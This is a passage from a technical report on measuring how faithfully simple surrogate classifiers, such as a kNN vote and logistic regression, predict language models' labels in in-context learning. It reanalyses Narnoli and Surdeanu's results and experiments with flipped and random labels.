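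The remaining option is to correlate the surrogate's log-odds, ln P(positive) − ln P(negative), with the target model's. A language model computes probabilities by dividing by a total over its whole vocabulary, but that total cancels in the subtraction, so the log-probabilities of the two label words are enough. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, define prediction fidelity as r², the square of this correlation. Their surrogates are openly available language models standing in for closed ones, but the formula also works for simple surrogates.

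Their results show that a pooled correlation can overstate a surrogate's fidelity. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, r² between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 overall, but 0.42 among questions with one true answer and 0.35 among those with the other. Much of the pooled correlation came from both models separating the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. As with kappa, the remedy is to check whether the surrogate still tracks the target model when the true answer is held fixed.

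r² also ignores offset, scale and sign. A surrogate whose log-odds were exactly the target model's with the sign reversed would score a perfect 1 and give the wrong label every time, so r² needs raw agreement beside it. For an unweighted vote the log-odds are infinite when the labels are uniform, and the researcher has to smooth them first, for instance by adding one imaginary demonstration of each label. Many interfaces rule the method out altogether. Chlenski and colleagues excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users any log-probabilities.

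### What to compare a fidelity figure with

Whether 72% agreement is good depends on how well simpler predictors do on the same queries. The simplest always predicts the most common label in the prompt. If a logistic regression matches the target model no more often than this predictor does, its word weights have added nothing. The unweighted vote over all the demonstrations can't do better than this predictor because it also always chooses the most common label. Its agreement of 0.716 on SST-2 is therefore the baseline for other surrogates.

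The target model's own zero-shot label is a harder baseline to beat. If it predicts the model's label better than the surrogate does, the model's labels probably come mostly from parametric memory. This seems likely on SST-2, where Krishna Kumar's demonstrations left about 90% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's zero-shot labels unchanged, while the kNN vote matches that model on only about 78% (calculated from Narnoli and Surdeanu's tables). The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide.

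A surrogate may also agree with the target model simply because it has learned the task, in which case the particular examples in the prompt hardly matter. To check, researchers can fit the same kind of surrogate to other labelled texts and compare its predictions with the target model's labels from the original prompt. When the demonstrations are the ten texts nearest to the query, the next ten make a demanding control because they are nearly as similar to it. If the control agrees with the target model as well as the original surrogate does, the original surrogate describes the task rather than this particular prompt.

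Running the target model itself on the other texts gives a complementary check, but replacing demonstrations usually changes their order as well. Li and colleagues separate the two effects by defining a default order for every set, grouping the examples by label and sorting them alphabetically.

These baselines set a floor. The ceiling is the target model's agreement with itself when its demonstrations are reordered. Suppose there are R orders, and n(c) of them lead to label c for a given query. There are two natural summaries:

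- share of the most frequent label = max n(c) / R
- pairwise self-agreement = Σ n(c) · (n(c) − 1) / (R · (R − 1))

In the earlier example, where seven orders out of ten gave "positive", the most common label's share is 0.70 and pairwise agreement is 0.53. Pairwise agreement is more familiar, and *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) averages its complement, pairwise disagreement, over several models' predictions. But the fidelity of a surrogate that ignores order cannot exceed the most common label's share, averaged over the queries. This limit comes out too high when R, the number of orders, is small (with a single order it is always 1), so two or three orders are too few.

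The runs with reordered demonstrations have to record each query's label, not only the spread in accuracy. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that spread for five random orders. The answer to a single query can depend heavily on the order. *OptiSeq* (2025) gives an example from a test of choosing software tools, which isn't classification, that Llama-3-8B-Instruct got right under only three of the six possible orders. Narnoli and Surdeanu report no runs with reordered demonstrations, so the ceiling for their SST-2 figure is unknown.

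### Uniform prompts, mixed prompts and intervals

When all the demonstrations in a prompt have the same label, the vote, the kernel regression and the logistic regression all return that label. These uniform prompts can show how often the target model departs from its demonstrations, but not which surrogate describes it best. They can also raise overall agreement considerably. If 60% of the SST-2 prompts had been uniform instead of 26%, with the same match rate in each group, overall agreement would work out to 79% instead of 72%, with no change in how GPT-4o-mini behaves. The number of demonstrations also affects overall agreement because it changes the share of uniform prompts. With thirty demonstrations, only 6% of the SST-2 prompts are uniform.

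Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem. For mixed prompts, the match rate of 66% works out to a kappa of about 0.32 if both classifiers use the two labels about equally often. This is a better guide than 0.44 to how well the vote describes GPT-4o-mini when the demonstrations conflict. Breaking the mixed prompts down by the size of the majority, such as nine to one or six to four, would be better still.

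Each fidelity figure also needs a confidence interval, and Klein and colleagues recommend computing it with the bootstrap. The researcher draws N queries at random, with replacement, from the N in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the measure, repeat this many times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each draw has to keep all of a query's labels together, including those from runs under different orders, because runs on the same query aren't independent. Chlenski and colleagues resample whole prompts this way, 1,000 times.

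For SST-2, a standard large-sample approximation gives these ranges (all arithmetic):

| Measure | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all prompts | 0.72 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Agreement, uniform labels | 0.87 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Agreement, mixed labels | 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Error consistency, all prompts | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The difference between uniform and mixed prompts is far too large to be due to sampling error. Error consistency is probably above 0, but its interval is wide for a test with 872 queries. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that intervals spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials. Small tests also tend to underestimate error consistency when one classifier is very accurate, because some bootstrap draws contain none of that classifier's errors and give a value of 0. In a test of 50 SST-2 sentences, GPT-4o-mini would make about four mistakes,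 too few to tell whether a surrogate shares them.

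## How often do surrogates give the same labels as language models on text?

Agreement depends heavily on the dataset. With ten demonstrations per prompt, the kNN vote gave the same label as GPT-4o-mini on 93% of the texts in one of Narnoli and Surdeanu's datasets and on 49% in another (calculated from their tables). On the film-review sentences of SST-2, agreement was 72%. Their figures do not fully support their conclusion that kNN can replace the language model whenever the demonstrations are relevant to the query.

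### Six datasets and three language models

AG News has news in four topics, and News Category has news in ten, such as "Travel" and "Parenting". SST-2 has sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and Implicit Prompts is the collection of offensive and inoffensive prompts mentioned earlier. The texts in AuTexTification are labelled by whether a person or a machine wrote them. The sixth dataset, which Narnoli and Surdeanu call SemEval-2019, has tweets labelled positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. They used all 872 test sentences of SST-2, all 1,655 test texts of Implicit Prompts and about 1,000 texts from each of the other datasets.

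The surrogates and the language models received the same retrieved demonstrations. The published prompt, written for GPT-4o-mini on AG News, presents each demonstration as a text with a known answer. It then continues, "According to the above provided examples, classify the following text", and asks for a label without an explanation. This wording encourages the model to rely on the demonstrations, so a neutral instruction might produce less agreement with the surrogates.

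These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations:

| Dataset | Labels | kNN vote | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 88% | 88% | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| News Category | 10 | 82% | 83% | 87% | 86% | 82% |
| Implicit Prompts | 2 | 78% | 78% | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 72% | 73% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| AuTexTification | 2 | 59% | 58% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
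| Tweets ("SemEval-2019") | 4 | 46% | 56% | 70% | 62% | 59% |

On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini scored 92% with anywhere from 1 to 30 demonstrations, while the vote rose from 68% to 73%. On the tweets, going from 1 to 30 demonstrations raised GPT-4o-mini from 58% to 74% and the logistic regression from 39% to 63%. The vote gained much less, ending at 47%.

### Agreement with GPT-4o-mini

The next table compares the vote's labels with GPT-4o-mini's on each text, again using ten demonstrations. The overall agreement and CAPA, the score that corrects for accuracy, are calculated from the published figures.

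| Dataset | Share of uniform prompts | Agreement, uniform | Agreement, mixed | Agreement, all | Kappa | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 49% | 99.4% | 81.9% | 91% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| News Category | 34% | 100% | 75.5% | 84% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| SST-2 | 26% | 87.5% | 65.8% | 72% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Implicit Prompts | 16% | 98.9% | 91.5% | 93% | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Tweets ("SemEval-2019") | 5% | 69.2% | 47.6% | 49% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
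| AuTexTification | 5% | 84.8% | 54.6% | 56% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

AG News provides the strongest support for the vote as a surrogate. Narnoli and Surdeanu separate prompts with mixed labels from prompts whose demonstrations all have the same label, to answer the objection that the vote and the language model agree only on the second kind. On AG News, they agree on 81.9% of the mixed prompts, which is high enough for a four-label task to answer the objection, although many of these prompts may still have the same label on nine of their ten demonstrations.

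The vote and GPT-4o-mini also make many of the same mistakes on AG News. The vote mislabels 12% of the stories and GPT-4o-mini 11%, yet their labels differ on only 9.5%. These figures imply that GPT-4o-mini also mislabels more than half of the stories that the vote gets wrong, compared with 11% if their errors were independent. Perhaps the model followed misleading demonstrations, or perhaps the dataset's labels for these stories are questionable and both classifiers reasonably contradict them. The model's zero-shot labels for the same stories would help to separate the two explanations.

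When the number of demonstrations increased from 10 to 30, agreement on AG News rose from 99.4% to 100% on uniform prompts and from 81.9% to 85.3% on mixed ones. But overall agreement fell from 90.5% to 88.8% (calculated) because fewer prompts were uniform. The drop therefore doesn't show that the vote described the model less well.

On AuTexTification, the two classifiers have almost equal accuracies (59% and 58%), but neither does the task well, since guessing would get half the texts right. The vote matches GPT-4o-mini on 56% of texts, barely more than the 51% expected if their errors were independent. Comparing only their accuracies would suggest that the surrogate imitates GPT-4o-mini about as well here as on AG News.

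The published kappa of 0.67 on News Category is hard to reconcile with the 84% agreement on that dataset. If the ten labels were equally common, 84% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.82. A kappa of 0.67 would require chance agreement of 51%, which would mean that roughly 70% of the stories belonged to a single category. Narnoli and Surdeanu found a kappa of 0.87 in a sample of 50 News Category prompts, which also suggests that 0.67 is too low. The kappas for AG News, SST-2, the tweets and AuTexTification appear consistent with their agreement rates.

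### Different language models, different agreement

Narnoli and Surdeanu report kappa on the full test sets only for GPT-4o-mini, but their tables of uniform and mixed prompts make it possible to calculate raw agreement with the vote for all three models:

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| News Category | 84% | 90% | 69% |
| Implicit Prompts | 93% | 81% | 22% |
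| SST-2 | 72% | 78% | 70% |
| AuTexTification | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| Tweets ("SemEval-2019") | 49% | 50% | 44% |

The AuTexTification row may be the most informative. Llama is apparently poor at detecting machine-written text, scoring only 54%, but it matches the vote on 70% of the texts, compared with the 51% expected if their errors were independent. With a single demonstration, Llama returned that demonstration's label on all 50 sampled prompts (a kappa of 1.00), while GPT-4o-mini's kappa on the same prompts was 0.06. Two language models that are about equally bad at a task can therefore differ greatly in how closely they follow the demonstrations.

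The 22% agreement between Qwen and the vote on Implicit Prompts can't be right if their accuracies are. If Qwen labels 50% of the prompts correctly and the vote 78%, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 28%. The same conflict appears with 20 and 30 demonstrations. Qwen may have often added words to its label, and such answers may have been counted as correct but not as matches. Qwen's agreement with the vote on this dataset is therefore unknown.

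### Relevant demonstrations

Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences between datasets to demonstration relevance, the share of a prompt's demonstrations that an annotator judges useful for labelling the query. In one of their examples, the query is the AG News headline "Airlines Agree to Cuts at O'Hare". The annotator marked nine of the ten retrieved stories as relevant, all of them about cutting flights at that airport. The tenth was about job cuts at American Airlines, and the annotator marked it as irrelevant, although it probably belongs to the same news category. The annotator seems to have considered how close a story's subject was to the query's at least as much as how useful the story was for choosing the label.

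One person rated 1,550 demonstrations per dataset, taken from 50 prompts with 1 demonstration, 50 with 10 and 50 with 20. A second person rated 60 of these per dataset, and the two agreed fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.7. Each language model also rated the demonstrations, so that ratings could cover the full test sets.

The models' ratings are a poor substitute for the person's. With ten demonstrations, the kappa between the first annotator and GPT-4o-mini was 0.05 on AG News and 0.06 on SST-2, and it didn't exceed 0.28 on any dataset. Narnoli and Surdeanu find it reassuring that GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly all the demonstrations that the person had called relevant. On SST-2 it accepted 99% of them, but it called 97% of all the demonstrations relevant, while the person called 60% relevant, so it would have accepted nearly all of the person's choices anyway.

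They then correlated relevance with kappa across the six datasets, once for each language model, surrogate and number of demonstrations. With twenty demonstrations the correlations were:

| Language model | Person's ratings, kNN | Person's ratings, logistic regression | Model's own ratings, kNN | Model's own ratings, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
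| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.45 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

They emphasise the first correlation, which is the highest they report (0.795 before rounding), and interpret it as relevance explaining up to 63% of the similarity in behaviour. Because it rests on six points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.98 (calculated here). For Qwen, the correlation disappears when the model rates relevance instead of the person. This could just mean that Qwen is a bad annotator, since the person's ratings of the same demonstrations still give a correlation of 0.51.

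Implicit Prompts has a kappa of only 0.33, even though the person judged 76% of its demonstrations relevant, nearly as many as on AG News (79%). Its kappa is low because the "offensive" label dominates, and its raw agreement is the highest of the six datasets. Raw agreement on the full test sets correlates at 0.99 with the person's ratings at ten demonstrations, with an interval from about 0.87 to nearly 1 (arithmetic). Relevance and agreement are therefore more closely linked for GPT-4o-mini than Narnoli and Surdeanu's analysis suggests.

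It is less clear that relevance changes how the model works. The paper's hypothesis is that language models rely on the demonstrations when these are relevant and fall back on parametric memory when they aren't. The same pattern could have a simpler explanation. Relevant neighbours usually make the vote correct, and a correct vote matches any language model that is also correct, whether or not that model used the demonstrations. Across the six datasets, relevance correlates with the vote's accuracy at 0.97 (arithmetic). The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with Llama's results on AuTexTification, where the person judging relevance rated only half of the single demonstrations relevant, but the model copied the demonstration's label every time.

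Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. They propose to test for one by swapping good demonstrations for bad ones while keeping the model, dataset and number of demonstrations fixed. They could also compare prompts within each dataset, since the language models rated every prompt in the full test sets. This would give hundreds of data points instead of six and remove differences between tasks, although prompts with relevant demonstrations may also be easier.

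The 50-prompt samples are also a weakness, because their results can differ from those on the full test set. On the tweets, GPT-4o-mini rated 57% of the demonstrations relevant in the sample and 87% in the full test set. On AuTexTification, when the number of demonstrations increased from ten to twenty, Llama's kappa with the vote fell from 0.67 to 0.35 in the sample, while raw agreement on all 1,000 texts rose from 70% to 72%.

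### Is the vote closer than the logistic regression?

Narnoli and Surdeanu also conclude that language models behave more like kNN than like logistic regression, and they describe the difference as small but consistent. For GPT-4o-mini with ten demonstrations, the average kappa over the six datasets is 0.49 for kNN and 0.48 for logistic regression. These figures come from the 50-prompt samples, where changing two or three labels out of 300 would erase this gap.

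The difference isn't consistent either. Across all three language models, with ten and twenty demonstrations, the vote has the higher kappa in 21 of 36 comparisons and the regression in 13, with two ties. For Llama with twenty demonstrations, the regression has the higher average kappa, at 0.61 against 0.56. On the tweets, the regression has the higher kappa in all six comparisons, which makes sense because it is also much more accurate there.

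Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because the two surrogates also differ in their features. Fitting a logistic regression and a distance-based vote to the same embeddings would separate the effect of the method from that of the features. Narnoli and Surdeanu also caution that a non-linear classifier, such as a small neural network, might match the language model's labels more closely than the regression did.

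### The tweets are probably from another dataset

Narnoli and Surdeanu cite SemEval-2019 Task 6 as the source of their tweets, but their data doesn't match that dataset. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes 14,100 tweets, 13,240 for training and 860 for testing. Annotators marked each tweet as offensive or not, and recorded the type and target of the offence. The surrogate experiment used 74,682 tweets for training and 1,000 for testing, all labelled by sentiment.

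A public collection called Twitter Entity Sentiment Analysis is a much better match and is probably the dataset used, though this is unconfirmed. *Dataset Overview*, which appears to be from a student data project, lists the same four labels and counts that add up to 73,824 training tweets after blank ones are removed. Another description, *Twitter Sentiment Analysis*, gives about 70,000 training and 1,000 validation messages. Narnoli and Surdeanu's example also has the name of a video game, Apex Legends, beside the dataset's name, which is consistent with each tweet being paired with an entity.

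If it is right, it changes how to read the results. The task in this collection is to judge a tweet's sentiment towards a named entity. For instance, "A outperforms B" is positive about A and negative about B. The printed AG News prompt contains only a text and its label. If the tweet prompts had the same form, the language models were not told which entity to judge, and some of their errors came from missing information. According to the collection's description, reproduced in Baselight's *Twitter Sentiment Analysis*, "irrelevant" messages count as neutral. But with four separate labels, a model that answered "neutral" for an irrelevant tweet was marked wrong.

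The collection also contains many rewordings of the same tweet. An excerpt in Hugging Face's *twitter sentimental analysis* shows several versions of one message about a fan's favourite game character, all labelled positive. In the printed example, four of the ten demonstrations are versions of one sentence, and two others are versions of one complaint. A vote over such neighbours can count the same evidence several times, so the ten demonstrations may hold much less information than ten unrelated tweets would.

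None of this invalidates the comparison, because the surrogates and the language models received the same tweets. But the 49% agreement is weak evidence of how well surrogates would detect offensive language, the task the dataset's name implies.

### Logistic regression on a language model's own vectors

Word counts are a weak basis for a surrogate, and Buckmann and Hill's experiments at the Bank of England suggest how much a surrogate could gain from better features. Their logistic regression on Llama 2's internal vectors averaged 80% accuracy with 100 training examples, 75% with 30 and 69% with 10. GPT-4 averaged 77% zero-shot. With enough examples, the regression beat GPT-4 on all but four of the tasks.

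Their film-review task resembles SST-2. With ten randomly chosen examples, the regression on Llama 2's vectors scored 85%. Narnoli and Surdeanu's regression on word counts scored 73% on SST-2 with ten examples retrieved to resemble the query. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough. By arithmetic, a surrogate with 85% accuracy could match GPT-4o-mini's labels on at most 93% of SST-2, and one with 73% accuracy on at most 81%. Part of that improvement would come from what Llama 2 learned in training, which makes it harder to say that the surrogate gets its labels from the demonstrations.

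These figures are upper limits on agreement, because Buckmann and Hill measured accuracy, not how often the regression gave the same label as GPT-4. In their test on offensive tweets, GPT-4 scored 70% and the regression scored 67% with 100 examples, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 37% to 97% of the tweets.

The regression is not a faithful surrogate for Llama 2's zero-shot answers. Those answers were right 62% of the time on average, while the regression trained on 100 examples was right 80% of the time, so the two must have disagreed on at least 18% of the texts on average. The regression was more accurate because it used information in the vectors that Llama 2's output did not reflect.

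In the experiment closest to a fidelity test, Buckmann and Hill prompted Llama 2 with two, three or five demonstrations per class on six of the tasks and compared its accuracy with that of a regression trained on the same number of examples. Prompting was consistently better on only two of the six. Comparing the two sets of labels text by text would have shown how often a surrogate fitted to demonstrations, with good features, gives the same labels as Llama 2.

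### Newer models and written reasoning

Narnoli and Surdeanu's paper appeared in the proceedings of a December 2025 conference, but it uses GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which date from 2024. Buckmann and Hill chose GPT-4 as their benchmark in late 2023. In their published prompt, Narnoli and Surdeanu ask for a label with no explanation, so their results don't cover models that reason in writing before they answer.

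The models of 2025 and 2026 may not show the same agreement. Among the three models tested, agreement differs by up to 21 percentage points on News Category and 14 on AuTexTification. A model that reasons in writing might compare the query with individual demonstrations, work out a rule that fits all of them, or ignore them and classify the text directly. Each approach would produce a different level of agreement with a vote.

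Higher model accuracy alone would lower the limit on agreement for some datasets. If a newer model labelled 97% of SST-2 sentences correctly, the vote, which is 72% accurate, could match it on at most 75% of the sentences, compared with at most 80% for GPT-4o-mini. Checking this requires only one set of labels from the newer model, because the vote's labels don't change unless the demonstrations do.

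## What happens when the model answers from what it learned in training?

A surrogate fitted to the demonstrations contains only the information in them and their labels. The target model also has parametric memory, which is what it learned in training, including the meaning of the query and of label words such as "positive". If the demonstrations are correct and close to the query, both sources usually lead to the same label. If the demonstrations say little about the query, or contradict what the model learned in training, the surrogate and the model can give different labels.

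The demonstrations give little information about the film-review query "A terrific cast, wasted on a dull script". The vote labels it "positive", but a language model can probably label it "negative" from what it learned in training. The same may be true of many of the SST-2 sentences that GPT-4o-mini labels correctly and the vote doesn't.

A conflict arises if the user flips the labels in the demonstrations. The surrogate then reverses its answer exactly. In a vote or a kernel regression, the two labels swap shares. In a logistic regression, the best-fitting weights and constant change sign, so p(x) becomes 1 − p(x). In general, if φ is any one-to-one renaming of the labels,

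surrogate's label after renaming = φ(surrogate's label before renaming),

apart from ties. Language models have no such symmetry, because the label words already have a meaning for them. A researcher can therefore change nothing in a prompt except the labels, work out in advance what the surrogate will return, and see whether the target model does the same.

### Ten poor demonstrations or none

Narnoli and Surdeanu tested their hypothesis that language models fall back on parametric memory when the demonstrations are poor. They took 50 queries from each dataset and ran every model twice, once zero-shot and once with ten poor demonstrations. A model that ignored the demonstrations would give the same labels both times. These are the kappas between the two runs:

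| Language model | AG News | News Category | AuTexTification | Implicit Prompts | SST-2 | Tweets ("SemEval-2019") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

Only 7 of these 18 kappa values exceed 0.6, where "substantial" agreement usually begins, and four of those seven belong to GPT-4o-mini. The median is 0.58. Narnoli and Surdeanu nevertheless write that the "vast majority" indicate substantial to near-perfect agreement. The individual values are also imprecise, since with 50 queries a kappa of 0.60 on two equally common labels has a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.82 (calculated for this report).

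The table shows that GPT-4o-mini's labels on three datasets hardly depended on the poor demonstrations. On AuTexTification, a kappa of 0.96 means that about one label in 50 changed, if the two labels were equally common. GPT-4o-mini scored only 58% on this dataset with ten retrieved demonstrations, so parametric memory can determine the model's labels even when many of them are wrong.

Narnoli and Surdeanu accept that low-quality demonstrations influenced the models where the values are low. On AuTexTification, poor demonstrations changed many of Llama's and Qwen's labels, which fits Llama's tendency to copy the label of a single demonstration there. Even bad demonstrations can apparently influence a model that has learned little that helps with the task. GPT-4o-mini's 0.13 on the tweets may have a different cause. Without demonstrations, a model has no information about how the dataset uses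 the label "irrelevant", and even unrelated tweets might provide some.

The experiment also lacks a control with good demonstrations. A high kappa shows only that the poor demonstrations made little difference, and good ones may make little difference too. In Krishna Kumar's test with correct demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept roughly 90% of its zero-shot labels on SST-2, which would be a kappa of about 0.80 if the labels were equally common. Narnoli and Surdeanu obtained a lower kappa, 0.68, from the same model with poor demonstrations. One might expect the reverse if the model relied more on memory when the demonstrations were poor. The comparison is rough, though, because the prompts differ and correct demonstrations mostly support the label the model would have given anyway.

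Narnoli and Surdeanu don't define what makes demonstrations "poor". The word could cover unrelated texts with correct labels, which give the model little to follow, or similar texts with wrong labels, which mislead it, and memory could play a different part in each case. Narnoli and Surdeanu also leave the surrogates out of this comparison. To show that memory explains the disagreements between a model and a vote, a researcher needs the vote's label for each query, the model's label with demonstrations, and the model's zero-shot label. If memory is responsible, the model's label with demonstrations should match its zero-shot label on most of the queries where the model and the vote disagree.

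### Random labels

Most of the evidence on how much the labels in the prompt matter comes from experiments without surrogates. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels of the 16 demonstrations in each prompt with labels drawn at random from the permitted set. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 on average for classification.

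No surrogate fitted to the demonstrations could stay accurate when their labels are random. On a task with two labels, a vote or a regression fitted to random labels matches the target model half the time on average, whatever the target model returns. If a model keeps nearly all its accuracy under random labels, its answers can't come mainly from how the prompt pairs texts with labels.

The demonstrations still helped the models in other ways. When Min and colleagues replaced the permitted labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label from the text. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The models therefore seem to have used the demonstrations to identify the available labels and the kind of text to expect. A surrogate can't use either piece of information unless the individual labels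 are also informative.

Some of the small drops are less informative than they appear, because three of the models, when asked directly for a label, did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct demonstrations. Wrong labels therefore couldn't hurt them much. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had a larger drop in one of the stronger set-ups, losing nearly 10 points on classification when every demonstration had a wrong label.

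### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Unlike random labels, which contain no rule for a model to learn, flipped labels contain a consistent rule that contradicts the model's training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels in prompts for six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test examples per task. It compared the answers with the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped rule would score below 50%.

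When the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped rule on 77.5% of the test examples. A model that reversed all its earlier answers would have scored 9.7% (100% minus 90.3%). Smaller models changed much less, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing. A surrogate that learned the rule well would have agreed with most of text-davinci-002's labels even under flipping, but it would have disagreed with most of the labels that the small models got right.

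Training a model to follow instructions can strengthen its reliance on memory. Under flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never fell below guessing. text-davinci-002, which also belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models, is an exception to this pattern. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though that training included none.

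When the labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, a model gets no help from the meaning of the label words. Lu and colleagues found that such labels lowered the performance of small models considerably but barely affected large ones. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the one with 540 billion scored well above it. Instruction tuning helped here, with the smallest Flan-PaLM model scoring 9.6 points higher than the corresponding PaLM model.

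Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used random and arbitrary labels to separate two abilities. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from the prompt and applying what the model learned in training, while task learning is picking up a new mapping from texts to labels. They tested three model families, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. With random labels, which allow only task recognition, accuracy stayed much the same as models grew or received more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight of these demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, which test task learning, accuracy rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with true labels.

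It is hard to choose labels that have no meaning for a language model. Pan and colleagues noticed that these models tend to associate even "0" with "negative", so they reassigned the symbols to classes for each prompt. Any remaining preference for a symbol then favoured neither class overall.

A model's ability to use what it learned in training may also interfere with its ability to learn from demonstrations. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context performance. It is therefore risky to assume that a model that is good at one is equally good at the other.

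Even when arbitrary labels prevent a model from using what it learned in training about the label words, it can still use what it learned about the texts. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might map the demonstrations back to concepts from training, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. Given the four film reviews with "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, a model could link "bar" to praise and then judge the query using what it learned about reviews in training. For "A terrific cast, wasted on a dull script", the model would return "foo", while the surrogate's vote would return "bar". The surrogate would mispredict the model's answer even though the model had learned the label mapping from the prompt.

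### Recent tests on open models

Krishna Kumar repeated the flipped-label experiment in 2025 on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Follows the flipped rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
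| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0% |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% | 46.3% | 0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |
| AG News (topics) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% |

On SST-2, a surrogate would match Llama less often under flipped labels than under true ones. The vote's accuracy in Narnoli and Surdeanu's experiment was 72%. If it followed the demonstrated rule that often under both sets of labels, and its errors were independent of Llama's, the two would agree on about 69% of sentences under true labels and about 51% under flipped ones (both figures calculated).

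The QQP result is odder because the flipped demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%, even though every label in them was wrong. This resembles Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations can help a model recognise the task even if it doesn't adopt their labels. A surrogate fitted to the same prompt couldn't benefit from these labels, because the better it learned the flipped rule, the less accurate it would be.

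On AG News, more than a third of Llama's labels matched neither the true topic nor the one the flipped rule required. The conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training apparently made its answers erratic, and neither a surrogate nor the true label would predict them well.

Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations can't override the meaning of label words in models of this size. The "semantic override rate" reported in support is zero by definition, because it counts labels that match both the true label and its flipped counterpart, which no label can do. The accuracy figures are better evidence, and they show that demonstrations have partial influence.

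The prompts may also partly explain why these results differ from those of Lu and colleagues. Krishna Kumar used eight demonstrations, while Lu and colleagues used 32 for a two-label task. Flipped demonstrations had more effect as their number grew. Performance on the sentiment tasks fell by 5 to 10 points with one and by more than 40 with eight. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted. Lu and colleagues' prompts contained only inputs and outputs, with no such instruction.

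Other recent results are mixed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone did badly with flipped labels on a reasoning task, in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and that fine-tuning did much better. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that even small models learned flipped labels on tasks about a given context.

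Liu's experiments with descriptions of dogs and cats show that the influence of what a model learned in training can disappear abruptly. When seven of the eight demonstrations had the label "cat", Qwen3-8B still labelled 42% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight did, this fell to 0%. A surrogate that takes a vote over all eight demonstrations returns "cat" in both cases, so as the model's accuracy on the dog descriptions fell, the surrogate's agreement with it would rise from 58% to 100% (calculated from the reported accuracies).

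Liu also replaced the labels with five nonsense words, assigned without regard to the animal. There was no rule to learn, but four models gave the five words between 42% and 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. This qualifies the finding about random labels, where the models could ignore which label went with which text because the correct labels still appeared in the demonstrations. When the correct word is missing from the demonstrations, a model may not return it even if it learned it in training.

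Neither Krishna Kumar nor Liu tested a model above 12 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would follow flipped labels more closely, but instruction tuning can cancel this out, as with Flan-PaLM. To find out how well a surrogate agrees with one of the largest systems of 2026, researchers would have to test it on that system.

### Column names and memorised datasets

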